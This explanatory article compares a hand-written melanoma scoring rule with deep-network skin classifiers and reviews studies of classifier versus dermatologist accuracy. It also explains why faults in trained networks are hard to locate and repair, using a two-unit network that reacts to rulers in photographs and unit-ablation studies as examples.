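# Image classifiers that match human accuracy and why their errors are hard to debug

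## How does a learned image classifier differ from a hand-written program?

An image classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes. It might label a close-up of a mole as melanoma, a deadly skin cancer, or as a harmless growth, and it might label a photograph of a dog by breed. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on millions of numbers called weights. A procedure called training sets the weights using images that people have already labelled, so nobody enters them by hand. On some tests these classifiers do as well as trained people.

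Image classifiers also make errors, but a programmer can't correct them by searching for the faulty instruction and rewriting it, as in ordinary software. Comparing a classifier with a hand-written program that does a similar job shows the difference most clearly.

### A melanoma checklist in eight lines

Dermatologists examine pigmented skin lesions through a dermatoscope, a hand-held lens that magnifies the skin about ten times. The ABCD rule is a checklist for that examination. Stolz (1994), in *ABCD Rule of Dermatoscopy*, started from 31 visible features in images of 62 benign moles (naevi, in medical language) and 95 early melanomas, and found that four of the features were enough to separate most of them. The doctor counts the axes across which the lesion is asymmetric (none, one or two), the eighths of its border where the pigment stops abruptly, the colours present from a list of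 six, and the structures present from a list of five, such as dots and streaks. Nachbar, Stolz and colleagues (1994), in *The ABCD rule of dermatoscopy*, give the weight for each count and the cut-offs for the total. As a program, the rule looks like this:

```
1  a = 1.3 * asymmetric_axes        (0 to 2)
2  b = 0.1 * abrupt_border_eighths  (0 to 8)
3  c = 0.5 * colours                (1 to 6)
4  d = 0.5 * structures             (1 to 5)
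5  score = a + b + c + d
6  if score > 5.45:           report "malignant"
7  otherwise if score > 4.75: report "suspicious"
8  otherwise:                 report "benign"
```

Someone who has never programmed can check this program against the printed checklist. Line 2 shows that a border that is sharp all the way round adds only 0.8 to the score, less than the 1.3 that a single asymmetric axis adds. A dermatologist who thinks borders should count for more can find the number that sets their weight and change it without touching the rest.

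Stolz fitted the weights statistically to part of the image collection, so the hand-written program also contains numbers derived from data. But it has only four of them, and each corresponds to a feature that a doctor can point to on the skin.

### Finding and fixing a fault

Suppose the programmer mistyped 1.3 as 0.13 in line 1. *ABCD Rule*, an online dermoscopy tutorial, lists six lesions with their counts, correct scores and laboratory diagnoses, which can be used to test the program. One of the melanomas has two asymmetric axes, three abrupt border segments, four colours and four structures, for a correct score of 6.9. The faulty program computes 4.56 and reports "benign".

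MIT's *Debugging* (2020), a course text, describes the usual method. The programmer starts with a small case that reproduces the error every time, here four numbers, then forms a hypothesis about where the fault lies and runs an experiment to test it. Comparing cases that pass with cases that fail is often the quickest way to find the fault. The program scores the tutorial's two symmetric lesions correctly but scores all four asymmetric ones too low, so the programmer suspects line 1. Printing `a` shows that it is 0.26, where the rule requires 2.6. The programmer corrects the line, reruns all six lesions, and keeps the failing melanoma as a permanent test in case a later change brings the error back.

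Real faults take longer to find, but the search works the same way. In *Scientific Debugging*, Zeller examines a sorting program that turns the input "11 14" into "0 11", and after four rounds of hypothesis and experiment traces the failure to one wrong value in line 36. Zeller calls the program code the basis of almost all debugging techniques, since every run of the program shares it. Reading the code also helps prevent bad repairs. The Debugging Book's *Introduction to Debugging* warns against fixing only the symptom, for instance by adding a line that returns the right answer for the one reported input. In the ABCD program, such a line would correct the score for the melanoma in the test but leave the other asymmetric melanomas with the wrong score.

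A program can also do exactly what its author intended and still be wrong about the patient. When Nachbar and colleagues tried the rule on 172 lesions before surgery, five melanomas scored below 5.45. Two were nodular melanomas, with scores of 4.9 and 5.3. The reason was visible in the counts, since neither lesion was asymmetric in both axes and neither had many colours or structures. The team suspected that the dermatoscope could not light up structures deep below the surface. Line 7 addresses such misses with the "suspicious" band, which, according to Stolz and Kunz in *ABCD rule*, exists to keep the number of missed melanomas as low as possible. All five missed melanomas scored above 4.75, so they fall within this band. As a result of using it, surgeons also remove more harmless moles.

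### Counting the errors

The results of that trial, at the 5.45 cut-off, fit in a small table.

| | Score above 5.45 | Score of 5.45 or less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 64 | 5 | 69 |
| Benign naevus | 10 | 93 | 103 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a test flags, here 64 of 69, or 92.8%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag, here 93 of 103, or 90.3%. Changing the cut-off to raise one tends to lower the other. A cut-off of 4.75 would have raised sensitivity in this trial to 100% but lowered specificity, because some of the naevi also scored between the two cut-offs. Each pair of figures therefore describes a test at only one cut-off.

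The AUC ("area under the curve") does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. With 69 melanomas and 103 naevi there are 7,107 pairs, and the AUC is the share in which the melanoma scores higher, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC is useful for judging a change to a rule. *Morphologic changes of pigmented skin lesions* (1999) describes adding a fifth item, E, for whether the patient had noticed the lesion changing over the past year. On 356 lesions, 73 of them melanomas, the AUC rose modestly, from 0.87 to 0.90, and anyone reading the rule can see that the new item produced the gain.

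### From counts to pixels

The eight-line program never handles an image. A person looks at the lesion, decides whether a bluish patch counts as a colour, and enters the result. Much of the skill lies in this step, and perhaps in noticing things the four counts leave out. *Reevaluation of the ABCD rule for epiluminescence microscopy* (1999) found that the rule improved the diagnoses of less experienced dermatologists but not of more experienced ones. Stolz and Kunz themselves accept that for several kinds of mole a doctor's overall impression is better than the calculated score.

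Writing the missing part by hand would require defining a streak or an asymmetry in terms of pixel values, under any lighting and at any angle. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes writing an image recognition program by hand as extremely challenging, if not impossible. A neural network avoids this difficulty by working from the pixels without hand-written definitions.

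Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues built a skin-disease classifier at Stanford (*Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, 2017). It is a convolutional network, the standard type for images at the time. Its input is a picture of 299 by 299 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for the amounts of red, green and blue, so the network receives 268,203 numbers.

The network first applies filters to the pixel values. A filter is a small grid of weights, say three by three, that slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies each pixel by the weight over it and adds up the products. For example, a filter might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. On a patch of even brightness, the products cancel and the sum is 0. On a patch with values of 10 on the left and 200 on the right, the sum is 600 − 30 = 570. This filter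 responds strongly wherever dark turns to light from left to right. An element called a unit computes each weighted sum and typically passes it on if it is positive, or passes on zero otherwise.

Units are arranged in layers. Each layer after the first takes the previous layer's responses as its input, so later units can respond to combinations, such as edges that form a texture or textures in a certain arrangement. In the Stanford network, the last layer before the output produces 2,048 numbers. The network then computes a score for each of 757 disease classes as a weighted sum of all 2,048 numbers. This step alone uses about 1.55 million weights, compared with four in the ABCD rule. The network rescales the scores so that they are positive and add up to 1. Adding the scores of the various melanoma classes gives a single score for melanoma.

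If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the classifier reports a malignant lesion. This step matches line 6 of the checklist, and a hospital could change the threshold as easily as it could change the 5.45 in that checklist. The definitions of sensitivity, specificity and AUC also stay the same. Nothing the classifier does before this step has a counterpart in the checklist.

### How training sets the weights

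Training begins with weights that give poor answers and improves them in small steps. For each labelled image the network computes its scores, and a formula called the loss turns the gap between those scores and the label into one number. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct class. If the label is melanoma and the network gives melanoma 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; if it gives melanoma 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. A method called backpropagation then works out, for every weight in the network, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Each weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

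new weight = old weight − learning rate × (change in loss per unit change in the weight)

The learning rate is a small number that keeps the steps short. Esteva and colleagues used 0.001, with a refined version of this formula. The process then repeats many thousands of times with other images. *Neural Software Analysis* (2020) calls this process by its standard name, stochastic gradient descent. "Stochastic" refers to the random choice of images for each step.

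Each training step adjusts all the weights by tiny amounts, and these adjustments together determine what the network computes. No one adds a rule about colours or borders. The Stanford team started with a network already trained on 1.28 million photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, many of them breeds of dog. They replaced its last layer and trained all the layers further on skin images. This further training is called fine-tuning.

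With so many adjustable numbers, a network can score well on its training images by fitting their peculiarities, so that score is a poor guide to how it will do on the next patient. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) defines what matters as the probability that the classifier's answer matches the true one on future data. Developers don't have future data, so they use a test set of images that play no part in training. Esteva and colleagues kept back 1,942 images with biopsy results for this purpose and made sure that no lesion in them also appeared, from another angle, among the training images. Stolz also set aside half of the collection when fitting the four-weight rule, which caught every melanoma in the half used for fitting and 98% of those in the other half. Zhang and colleagues note, however, that test data usually fail to represent future data fully.

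### "Software 2.0"

The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy named this way of making programs "Software 2.0" in a 2017 essay of the same name. As *Wasted large language models* (2026) summarises his argument, Software 1.0 is code that people write, while in Software 2.0 the instructions to the computer are a network's weights. *Agility in Software 2.0* (2021) points out that, for many tasks, collecting and labelling good examples is easier than writing code to turn the input into the output.

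The essay is best known for the idea that training replaces written code. This is true of the part of a skin classifier that turns pixels into scores, but less true of the whole system, since ordinary code still loads the photograph, shrinks it to 299 by 299 pixels and applies the threshold. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) takes this milder view, arguing that learned weights widen what counts as software but do not replace software engineering. *What's Software 3.0?* (2025) reports that Karpathy has since added a third stage, in which people instruct language models in plain language. The stages have also begun to mix. In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that directly change a trained network's weights.

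### Three places for a fault

When a trained classifier calls a melanoma benign, the fault may lie in the training code, in the data or in the weights.

The training code is ordinary software, so programmers can debug it in the usual way. If the code that loads images swaps red and blue during training but not in the clinic, a programmer can reproduce the error, find the line and correct it. The team must then retrain the network, because the old weights still reflect the swapped colours. Bugs in the software libraries that supply the training algorithms can be handled the same way.

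Errors can also come from faults in the training data rather than in the code. Some of the Stanford training images came from online collections in which dermatologists had supplied the diagnosis, not always with a biopsy, so some labels were probably wrong. The collection may also contain too few examples of some types of lesion. Fixing either problem means correcting the labels or adding images, then retraining the classifier.

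The remaining place to look for a bug is the weights. *Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems* (2020) lists bugs "in the model itself" as a separate category, which show up as an unexpected output for a given input. Zhang and colleagues also describe developers reproducing, locating and fixing a bug and then retesting, but they would look for it in the data, the training program and the library. On this view, the trained network is a product of those three. The difference matters when the code runs as intended and the labels are right, but a particular melanoma still scores below the threshold. A developer can print every weight involved in that score, just as the programmer printed the value of `a`, but has no list of what those weights should be.

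## Do image classifiers match human accuracy?

On well-known tests, image classifiers caught up with trained people in 2015 for everyday objects and animals, and in 2017 for skin lesions. Results from recent studies in clinics are more mixed. The classifier does better in some, the doctors do better in others, and in many each does better on a different measure.

### Objects and animals

The comparison for objects and animals comes from ImageNet, the collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that the Stanford skin classifier was first trained on. In the yearly ImageNet competition, a classifier could make five guesses for each photograph, and it made an error only if none matched the label. Google's GoogLeNet network won in 2014 with an error rate of 6.7%.

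The organisers also measured human error on the same task, relying mainly on two annotators who had learned to recognise a large share of the classes (*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). One of them, Andrej Karpathy, labelled 1,500 photographs and got 5.1% wrong, while GoogLeNet got 6.8% of the same photographs wrong. The second annotator labelled 258 and got 31 wrong (12%), while GoogLeNet got 15 of those wrong (5.8%). Labelling took about a minute per photograph on average, but several minutes for some dog breeds, birds and monkeys.

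Early in 2015 a Microsoft team reported a network with an error rate of 4.94%, and a Google team soon reported 4.8%. Both rates are below the 5.1% that people often quote as the human error rate, but that figure comes from one practised person. A second annotator's error rate was more than twice as high. However, the two annotators tended to err on different photographs. Of the 204 photographs they had in common, they both mislabelled only about 2.4%, while GoogLeNet mislabelled 4.9%. A network that beats one practised person might therefore still make more errors than two people who combine their answers well.

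Such small differences in accuracy are also hard to interpret because many photographs show several objects but carry only one label. For *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators chose the main object in 2,156 of these photographs, and in 650 of them most annotators chose something other than the official label. Networks still predicted the official label much more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random. They may have learned patterns in how the collection was labelled as well as what the objects look like, which would give them an advantage over a person new to the collection.

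In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), experts reviewed the mistakes that the best networks still made. Nearly half were valid alternative labels, according to *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), but about 40% were errors that a human reviewer could easily spot. Because the official scores count those valid labels as mistakes, they understate how accurate the networks are.

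### The Stanford skin test

Esteva and colleagues applied this kind of comparison to medicine. They gathered 129,450 images of 2,032 skin diseases from 18 online repositories and Stanford's medical centre, about a hundred times as many as earlier projects used. They used nearly all of the images for training and validation. Most were ordinary photographs, and 3,374 were dermoscopic images.

In a preliminary test, the classifier sorted images into benign growths, malignant growths and conditions that are not growths. It was right 72.1% of the time, while two dermatologists scored 65.6% and 66.0% on a subset of the same images. The gap was much smaller with nine disease groups, where the classifier scored 55.4% and the dermatologists scored 53.3% and 55.0%. The team considered these results inconclusive because many of the labels were based on a dermatologist's opinion and not a biopsy.

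The main comparison used only images with a biopsy result. It had three tasks, each with at least 21 dermatologists.

| Task | Malignant | Benign | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common skin cancers or seborrhoeic keratoses (harmless warty growths), photographs | 65 | 70 | 25 |
| Melanomas or moles, photographs | 33 | 97 | 22 |
| Melanomas or moles, dermoscopic images | 71 | 40 | 21 |

For each image, the dermatologists said whether they would biopsy or treat the lesion, or reassure the patient. Each dermatologist's answers give one sensitivity and one specificity, which plot as a single point. The classifier gives each image a score, so the team could vary the threshold from 0 to 1 and plot a curve. If a dermatologist's point lies below the curve, the classifier would have caught more cancers at some threshold with no more false alarms. Most of the dermatologists' points lay below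 the curve. The area under the curve (AUC) was above 0.91 in all three tasks, and it changed by less than 0.03 on the full test sets of 707, 225 and 1,010 images.

The paper concludes that the classifier performed on par with the experts, which is a fair reading of a small test. The second task included only 33 melanomas, so each one changes the sensitivity by three percentage points. The curve also shows the classifier's results at every threshold, an advantage it would not have in a clinic, which has to pick one in advance. The comparison with the average dermatologist is also slightly unfair to the doctors, because two equally skilled doctors, one cautious and one relaxed, can both be on a curve that bows outward while their average falls below it.

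*The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* lists two later, larger tests on stored images. In a 2018 study by Haenssle, a network did better than most of 58 dermatologists, and in a 2019 study by Brinker, another network did better than 136 of 157.

### Doctors and classifiers in 2026

Prospective studies collect cases from patients as they come in, which is closer to ordinary practice than testing on stored images. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 such studies with more than 2,500 patients. Classifiers working alone had a sensitivity of 80.9% and a specificity of 75.6%, compared with 78.6% and 75.2% for dermatologists.

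On average, classifiers and dermatologists are about equal, but results vary widely. Individual classifiers caught from 16.4% to 100% of the melanomas, and groups of dermatologists caught from 41.8% to 96.6%. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, a second pooled analysis, found classifiers slightly behind on sensitivity (75.7% against 77.3%) and ahead on specificity (85.9% against 79.3%), again with wide margins of error.

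Studies in which classifiers and people judged the same lesions are more informative. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues found three, by MacLellan (2021), Menzies (2023) and Winkler (2023). The table below adds two. Heinlein and colleagues (2024) worked with eight German university hospitals, and their figures come from *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis*. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) followed the first three months of a classifier called DERM at a National Health Service (NHS) hospital in north-west England. Its figures are for all skin cancers, and the others are for melanoma.

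| Study | Classifier sensitivity | Classifier specificity | Dermatologist sensitivity | Dermatologist specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacLellan, first classifier | 88.1% | 78.8% | 96.6% | 29.3% |
| MacLellan, second classifier | 83.1% | 75.3% | 96.6% | 29.3% |
| Menzies, first classifier | 50.9% | 94.0% | 61.8% | 85.5% |
| Menzies, second classifier | 16.4% | 98.3% | 61.8% | 85.5% |
| Winkler | 81.6% | 88.9% | 84.2% | 72.1% |
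| Heinlein | 92.1% | 67.3% | 73.4% | 82.8% |
| Earnshaw | 95.3% | 21% | 88.5% | 61% |

Neither side leads on both measures in any row. A rough ranking by the average of sensitivity and specificity puts the classifier ahead in Winkler's study (85% against 78%), the two nearly level in Heinlein's (80% against 78%), and the dermatologists well ahead in Earnshaw's (75% against 58%). But this average treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, which few patients would accept.

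DERM's sensitivity in the English study counts in its favour, but the dermatologists' 88.5% understates how many cancers they would have caught. They were suspicious enough to order a biopsy of the lesions counted there, even when they had not listed cancer as the most likely diagnosis. DERM was much worse at naming the exact disease, getting 91 of 318 biopsied lesions right, against 196 for the dermatologists. Part of this gap is deliberate. Earnshaw and colleagues give the example of a lesion that is 95% likely to be a benign mole and 5% likely to be a melanoma, which DERM might still report as melanoma to be safe. Even so, when dermatologists checked the cases that DERM had judged benign, they found four cancers, none of them a melanoma. The hospital discharged 274 of the 1,230 lesions without a face-to-face appointment.

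The makers of such products report even higher sensitivity. Dermsquared's *AAD* (2026) reports that DERM+, a version of Skin Analytics' DERM, caught 93.7% of melanomas in a study by the company. DermEngine's *Can AI help skin cancer pathways maintain high sensitivity* (2026) reports that a product from DermEngine's maker flagged 296 of 298 skin cancers among 1,024 lesions referred to the NHS. Sensitivity alone is weak evidence of accuracy, since a classifier that flagged every lesion would score 100%.

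Classifiers have done worse in Australia. Researchers at Charles Sturt University reviewed two years of records, covering 490 lesions in 332 patients, from a dermatology practice that used a whole-body scanning system with AI risk scores. Dermatologists identified almost 97% of the melanomas and the system about 81%, according to the university's *AI no match for skin cancer specialists in detecting melanomas* (2026). Records of this kind tend to overstate doctors' accuracy, because if a dermatologist wrongly dismisses a melanoma, nobody sends it to a laboratory and it may never be counted.

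Doctors' accuracy also depends on their experience. Anriot and colleagues tested this in *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*, published in July 2026. LaGrego (2026) reports in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that 652 physicians took tests drawn from 1,117 cases, choosing among nine diagnostic categories. Each case included a photograph, a dermoscopic image and the patient's details. The researchers deliberately included rare and difficult lesions and kept the uneven picture quality of everyday practice. They gave the same task to an older convolutional network and to PanDerm, a foundation model (a large network trained broadly and then adapted to particular tasks).

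| | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Older convolutional network | 56.7% |
| Physicians with under 1 year of dermoscopy | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic images only | 72.2% |
| Physicians with over 10 years of dermoscopy | 74.2% |

PanDerm outperformed doctors with less than three years of experience, roughly matched those with three to ten, and did worse than the most experienced. It did better at separating benign from malignant lesions, with an AUC of 0.91 against 0.78 for the physicians' combined judgement and a specificity of 94% against 65%, but the experts had the highest sensitivity. An earlier Scimex press release, *Dermatology AI is better than doctors at detecting melanoma*, announced that PanDerm outperformed doctors, which now looks true of many doctors but not of the most experienced, at least on cases this hard.

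### Phone apps and language models

Classifiers sold directly to the public have a much weaker record. A Northwestern Medicine team tested ten skin-cancer apps on photographs of lesions from nearly 200 patients and published the results on December 1, 2026. None of the apps met the team's benchmarks for both flagging worrying lesions and ruling out harmless ones, according to ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026). One app missed all 20 biopsy-confirmed melanomas. These results are consistent with a 2020 review by Freeman, cited in *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, in which the sensitivity of phone apps ranged from 0% to 97%.

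People can also show a picture of a mole to a general-purpose language model. *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026) compares two of the most capable models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, with Inception v3, the much older network design that the Stanford team used. Magnus Lynch, a dermatologist, fine-tuned Inception v3 on 68,011 public skin images, which took about twenty minutes on one graphics processor. Lynch then showed all three systems a close-up photograph and a dermoscopic image of each of 200 biopsied lesions and gave them six diagnoses to choose from.

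Inception v3 gave the correct diagnosis for 125 lesions, GPT-6 Astra for 84 and Claude Fable 5.1 for 85. Allowing a second guess raised the totals to 173, 134 and 138. Inception v3's lead is too large to be chance, and it shows that general ability does not guarantee skill at a narrow visual task.

The test may have favored Inception v3, because the test images came from the same international archive as the training images. Lynch removed every picture of the test lesions and patients from the training data, but the two sets may still share clinics and cameras. The language models had no comparable training for the task, and Lynch tried only one prompt, at default settings. No doctors took the test, so it cannot show how any of the three models compares with people.

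Inception v3 also did poorly on melanoma, the most important diagnosis. It recognised 13 of 30 melanomas, against 8 for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Claude Fable 5.1, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. It mistook 14 of the other 17 for harmless moles or warty growths. GPT-6 Astra mistook 14 melanomas for basal cell carcinoma, a less dangerous cancer, but a patient with that diagnosis would still get treatment.

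### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers choose the lesions. Biopsy gives the most reliable diagnosis, but doctors biopsy only lesions that worry them, so the benign lesions in biopsy-confirmed test sets are unusually suspicious. Lynch notes that excised moles are harder to recognise as harmless. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues pooled 11 studies, 9 of which included only lesions that already looked suspicious or only pigmented ones. They expect this selection to make specificity look lower and sensitivity look higher than in everyday practice.

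One Australian study suggests that a classifier's accuracy can vary widely between settings. In *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial classifier in two Queensland clinics on 373 lesions that experienced doctors suspected of being melanoma. It flagged 72 of the 114 melanomas, a sensitivity of 63.2%, and its AUC was about 0.6, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. In European and American studies, the same device had sensitivities of 81.6% to 97.1%. The Queensland melanomas were mostly at the earliest stage, confined to the top layer of the skin, and none was more than a millimetre deep. This may explain part of the gap, but Miller and colleagues did not establish the cause.

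Measured accuracy also depends on how errors are counted. In the MacLellan study, the dermatologists' specificity was only 29.3%, but the researchers had every lesion removed and treated the dermatologists' decisions about what to do with a lesion as diagnoses of melanoma. A doctor may want to remove a doubtful mole as a precaution without concluding that it is cancer.

Dermatologists who see only a photograph also lack information they would have in the clinic, such as the patient's age and whether the lesion has changed, a limitation Esteva and colleagues acknowledged in their own test. In Haenssle's study, the dermatologists' AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.82 when they received clinical information and close-up photographs as well as the dermoscopic image. More information does not always help a classifier. Anriot and colleagues also tested a version of PanDerm that used clinical photographs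 and patient details, and it was 66.3% accurate, compared with 72.2% for the version that used dermoscopic images alone.

The choice of threshold explains many of the lopsided rows in the table of head-to-head studies. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes the PROVE-AI study, which fixed a threshold in advance to catch 95% of melanomas. On 603 lesions, 95 of them melanomas, the classifier reached a sensitivity of 96.8% but a specificity of 37.4%, so it flagged about six in ten of the other lesions. Nearly all the participants were White, so the figures may not hold for darker skin. When a classifier's AUC is as low as 0.6, as in Queensland, no threshold gives both good sensitivity and good specificity.

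Whether a classifier matches human accuracy can also depend on which doctors it is compared with. *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis* reports pooled sensitivity of 86.3% and specificity of 78.4% for classifiers, compared with 64.6% and 72.8% for generalist doctors. A classifier can be more accurate than a family doctor but less accurate than a specialist. The relevant comparison is with the doctors it would replace or assist.

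### What the percentages mean for 1,000 people

Suppose a clinic examines one lesion on each of 1,000 people, and 2% of them have melanoma. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, better than most of the results above. It flags 19 of the 20 people with melanoma (95%) and wrongly flags 196 of the 980 without it (20%).

| | Melanoma | No melanoma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
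| Flagged | 19 | 196 | 215 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 784 | 785 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 215 people with a positive result have melanoma, or about one in eleven. A negative result is much more informative, since only one of the 785 people who receive it has the disease.

The same classifier would look far better on a test set in which half the lesions are melanomas. Out of 500 melanomas and 500 benign lesions, it would flag 475 melanomas and 100 benign lesions, so 83% of its alarms would be correct. Its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases, and only how common melanoma is has changed.

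Overall accuracy is an especially poor guide when a disease is rare. The classifier correctly diagnoses 803 of the 1,000 people. A program that always reported "benign" would correctly diagnose 980 but find no melanomas.

The same arithmetic applies to dermatologists. With their pooled sensitivity of 78.6% and specificity of 75.2%, they would find about 16 of the 20 melanomas and raise about 243 false alarms. Those figures come mostly from lesions that had already worried someone, so dermatologists would probably raise fewer false alarms among 1,000 ordinary patients.

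## Why can nobody point to the faulty line?

The clinic in the last example missed one melanoma among its 1,000 patients. If a hand-written program had made this error, a developer would reproduce it, find the faulty line and correct it. A classifier's error is just as easy to reproduce, since the same photograph normally gets the same low score. The other steps are harder, because the developer must first decide whether the low score is a fault at all.

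### No specification

A specification is an exact statement of the correct output for every input. The printed ABCD rule is a specification for the eight-line program, and the programmer used it to see that `a` should have been 2.6, not 0.26. Nobody has written a specification of melanoma in terms of pixels. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, points out that developers need machine learning in exactly those cases where they can't express the behaviour they want as ordinary program logic. If someone could write the specification, a programmer could turn it into code and wouldn't need a network.

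Labelled images are a partial substitute. The Stanford collection has a diagnosis for each of its images, but it doesn't include a new patient's photograph. A biopsy can later show that the classifier's answer was wrong for that patient, but not what any of the weights should have been.

Developers can also write down parts of a specification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, recommend explicit statements about a classifier's behaviour that a test could prove false. A developer might state, for example, that turning a photograph upside down should not change the diagnosis. A list of these statements can expose some errors, but no such list would define melanoma.

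### Errors that may not be defects

The clinic's classifier misses one melanoma in twenty at its chosen threshold, so the threshold alone may explain this miss. A lower threshold could catch this melanoma but would also cause more false alarms.

Some photographs may also lack the information needed for a correct diagnosis. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2026) trained 25 networks of five designs on a public collection of dermoscopic images, varying which images were held out so that each one served as a test case. Every design got the same 823 images wrong, whereas at most three such images would be expected if the errors had fallen at random.

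Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then judged 190 of the difficult images and 80 easy ones, which the networks had classified correctly. They were right on 66.2% of the easy images but only 29.6% of the difficult ones. On the difficult images, their agreement with the labels was barely better than chance. They also had trouble with 18 of the 270 images because of blur or other problems with image quality.

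Wrong labels could produce the same result, since a wrong label makes both the network and the doctor look mistaken. Cino and colleagues think this unlikely because, of the 254 difficult images whose label source they traced, 245 had a laboratory diagnosis. But laboratory diagnoses are less certain than their argument requires.

Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, asked eight expert pathologists to review 792 suspicious lesions from eight German hospitals. All eight agreed on only 53.5% of them, and on only 10 of the 73 melanomas that had not yet grown below the top layer of skin. The panel disagreed with the hospital's own pathologist in 14.9% of cases. It changed 23 diagnoses from melanoma to mole and 15 from mole to melanoma. A classifier that disagreed with the hospital about one of those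 38 lesions might have been right.

A single wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of a defect. A pattern is much stronger evidence, for example if a classifier tends to flag moles photographed beside a ruler. A developer can test for this without an agreed diagnosis, because if the same mole gets different answers with and without a ruler beside it, one of the answers must be wrong.

### A faulty network with two units

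A very small network can have this defect. Its inputs are `a`, the irregularity of the lesion on a scale from 0 to 1, and `r`, which is 1 if the photograph includes a ruler and 0 if not. Its two units are h1 and h2, and it flags a lesion if its score is positive.

```
h1    = max(0, 2a + r - 1)
h2    = max(0, 2a - r)
score = 2*h1 + h2 - 1
```

Suppose a harmless mole has an irregularity of 0.4. Without a ruler, h1 is 0 and h2 is 0.8, so the score is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and the network correctly does not flag the mole. With a ruler, h1 rises to 0.8 and h2 falls to 0, so the score is 1.6 − 1 = 0.6 and the network flags it. The ruler lowers the irregularity needed for a flag from 0.5 to 0.25. Real classifiers have learned similar cues, including the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions.

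The obvious place to look for the fault is h1, which jumped when the ruler appeared. The table shows how three attempted repairs change the results for the mole and for a melanoma with an irregularity of 0.6.

| Photograph | Original score | h1 deleted | Ruler weight in h1 set to 0 | Both ruler weights set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole, no ruler | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Mole with ruler | 0.6 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
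| Melanoma, no ruler | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Melanoma with ruler | 1.6 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

Deleting h1 corrects the error on the mole, but the network now misses the melanoma when there is a ruler in the photograph. That melanoma is a broken case, one that the network classified correctly before the repair and wrongly after it. The deletion fails because h1 responds to irregularity as well as to the ruler. When a ruler is present, h1 contributes 2.4 to the melanoma's score and h2 only 0.2.

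A narrower repair, setting the ruler's weight to zero only in h1, breaks the same case. Setting it to zero only in h2 makes the original error worse, raising the mole's score from 0.6 to 1.4. Moving the threshold doesn't help either, because the mole with a ruler and the melanoma without one both score 0.6, so any threshold that classifies the mole as benign does the same to the melanoma.

Setting both ruler weights to zero fixes everything. A developer who tested one weight at a time would never find this fix, because zeroing either weight alone doesn't work.

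Even this repair works only if the ruler is a separate, named input. In a photograph, a ruler is a pattern spread over thousands of pixels, and it can appear anywhere and at any angle. The same pixels show skin in the next patient's picture. A filter that responds wherever dark turns to light responds to the marks on a ruler and to the border of a mole, so setting its weights to zero would remove information about both.

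### Deleting parts of real networks

Fault localisation means finding the part of a program or network that causes an error. For networks, the usual experiment is ablation, which means deleting a part and measuring what changes.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) deleted single units from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Deleting a unit that responded to beds reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but reduced accuracy by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. So researchers can sometimes work out what a unit contributes.

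That knowledge would be of limited use for repairing an error. A developer who deleted the bed unit to stop the network from mistaking other rooms for bedrooms would also make it miss many real bedrooms. A class usually depended on several units. Deleting the five most important units for a class lowered accuracy on it by about 28 points on average, and deleting ten lowered it by more than 40. Deleting a unit also slightly improved accuracy on a few unrelated classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also reports gains for some classes, and finds that several units can carry the same feature, which helps a network withstand damage.

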